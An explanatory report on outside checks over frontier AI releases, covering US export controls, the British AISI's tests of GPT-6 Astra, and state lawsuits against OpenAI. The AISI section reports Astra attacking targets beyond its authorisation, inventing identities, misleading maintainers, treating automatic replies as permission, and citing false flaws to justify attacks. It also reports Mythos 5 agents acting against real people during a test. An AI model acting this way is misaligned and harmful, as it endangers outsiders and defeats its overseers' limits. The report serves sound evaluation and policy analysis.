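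Limiting access creates a different kind of unfairness, because approved organisations can find and repair flaws in their software before others have the tool. De Mooy puts their number at roughly 100, and the government has not published how it chose them. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access before an election and refusing the other. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, though outsiders would not know if it had.

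Some critics think the June order was a reprisal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" and raised the suspicion that officials cared less about the model than about their quarrel with Anthropic over military use. A federal judge later found that the administration had unlawfully punished the company in that quarrel, so the suspicion is not far-fetched. But OpenAI, which had announced its own deal with the Pentagon in late February, also had to limit a launch two weeks after the order. This suggests that officials were at least partly worried about hacking. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was an honest security decision or a vindictive one.

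Export rules normally let a company appeal within the government. The courts are a weaker route. If the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Anthropic could not have used the ordinary statute for challenging agency decisions, though it might still have argued that the order was unconstitutional. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a judge took about three weeks to temporarily block the first designation. At that speed, a ruling on the export controls would have come after the models were available again.

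Members of the public have even less say. Customers lost a tool overnight without being asked what they used it for, and people who thought Fable 5 too dangerous had no more say in its return on 1 July. The public may also learn less about what the government finds, since De Mooy reports that within days of the order the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

The Congressional Research Service explainer *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes another risk for companies that take part. The government would hold sensitive details about several developers' models in one place, which would make its systems an attractive target for hackers.

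Better procedure would also leave a practical gap, because the government reviews one model at a time, but the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together. De Mooy argues that a review should cover the whole system, including the tools and data the agents can reach and what happens when one agent passes its mistakes to another. A test of a single agent could easily miss those effects.

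### The British tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI has no power to approve or block a model. It tests models under what it calls "voluntary collaborations" with developers, and its influence comes mainly from telling them, and sometimes the public, what it found.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and published the results on 28 September. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target uses, so that the target installs the harmful code itself. Several AI models had recently attacked real projects this way during tests of their hacking ability, and AISI wanted to know whether Astra would too.

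The researchers gave Astra difficult hacking exercises with a list of the computers it was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be open. Another AI model simulated the results of each action, so Astra touched no real system. The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times. Most scenarios began with a summary of hours of unsuccessful work, which let the researchers see how Astra behaved late in a long task without running the whole task.

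| Model | Runs that reached the last stage of an attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of scenarios) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The two exact percentages come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. In the worst runs, Astra invented identities, misled an outside project's maintainers, and tried to get harmful code into the project, though nobody had suggested this. Some runs ended because Astra used up its budget at an earlier stage, so a longer test might have produced higher figures.

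Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most, the researchers added a sentence telling it that anything not listed was off limits. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, but in those four Astra still carried out an attack that the instructions plainly ruled out.

In the same ten scenarios, without the extra sentence, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, which told it to go on and use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. Sometimes it had already noted that no human had written the message. A company that leaves an agent running overnight with a similar automatic reply might wrongly think that a person was still in charge.

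The 29.2% is the rate at which Astra attacked outsiders in scenarios that AISI designed to bring out this behaviour, not in ordinary tasks. Few users ask a chatbot to break into a computer after hours of failure. The researchers also switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, which they think would probably have stopped much of what they saw. If the filters stopped nine attacks in ten, a number chosen only for illustration, the rate would fall to about 3%. The released product has the filters, so its rate in the same scenarios is probably well below 29.2%, but AISI did not measure it.

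Astra may also have realised that it was in a simulation. It sometimes justified an attack by pointing out real mistakes in the simulated environment. At other times it cited mistakes that did not exist, as when it insisted that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and must be fake. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may explain part of the rise from earlier models, but cannot say how much. In any case, Astra did not follow its instructions about what it could attack.

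The result is important because OpenAI had found the reverse. In OpenAI's test, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. Both tests ran without the usual safeguards, but they used different tasks, so both results can be correct. Outside tests are most useful when they cover something the developer's tests did not. In this case, a reader who had seen only OpenAI's result would have concluded that the problem had been solved in Astra.

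The tests did not stop the release, and nothing published shows that they delayed it. OpenAI had some of the evidence in time, because its system card included results from an earlier, less realistic version of AISI's test. The full results became public 25 days later. OpenAI may have relied on its filters to deal with the problem, which would be reasonable for ordinary users. Relying on filters is less reassuring for security professionals, because OpenAI planned to give them more of Astra's hacking abilities and they presumably meet fewer filters.

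AISI also tested the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks after the model's release. Both models broke into a simulated company network built without any deliberate weakness, again with the safeguards off. This test measured what the models can do, which they may rarely do unprompted, so the December and September results measure different things.

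Outside testing can itself be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, during one of AISI's routine tests, AI agents took what AISI described as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later traced the attack to Anthropic's Mythos 5. It also disclosed the incident and tightened its security. If a law required several outside bodies to test each model with its safeguards off, each body would need a test environment at least as secure as the developer's.

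AISI's access could also shrink. Conner asks whether the secret American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the public could lose the outside tester that publishes the most.

### Florida's request to stop new models

In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and asked for an injunction to block the company from developing new models. The injunction would have gone further than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because it would have applied before a model existed. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

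An injunction is hard to get before trial because the plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win the case and that money paid later could not repair the harm. Florida's complaint, like those of the eight states that followed it in October, is about what OpenAI's existing products did to people. Evidence that ChatGPT harmed a teenager may support an order to change ChatGPT, but it is much weaker support for banning a model that nobody has trained yet and that might be safer. A narrower order, such as one requiring certain tests before the next release, would fit the evidence better.

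California's November lawsuit also seeks an injunction, and its argument is more direct. The state objects to how OpenAI tests its models, and the company will keep testing new ones, so a judge could order better containment without predicting what a future model will do.

Courts follow the fairest procedure of any outside check. The judge hears both sides, explains the decision, usually in public, and can be overruled on appeal. But someone has to bring a case, usually after an injury, and a judge cannot test whether the next model is dangerous.

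### The checks compared

In the table, "appeal" means a way for the developer to challenge the decision. None of these checks gives a member of the public a reliable way to contest a release in advance.

| Check | Does it come before release? | Can it stop a release? | Does it give reasons? | Can the developer appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The report is normally due by release, but needs no approval | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, to the developer | Yes, in the EU's courts |
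| California's SB 53 | The report is due by release | No | The state makes no release decision | Only against a penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, through required disclosures | No | The state makes no release decision | Only against a penalty |
| US voluntary framework | Yes, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Not formally, but officials delayed GPT-5.6's general release | None published | No published procedure |
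| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | No, they came three days after Fable 5's release | Yes | None published | Perhaps within the government; court review is limited |
| AISI's tests | Often, though the results may come out later | No | Yes, when it publishes | There is no decision to appeal |
| A court injunction, as Florida requested | It can | Yes | Yes | Yes |
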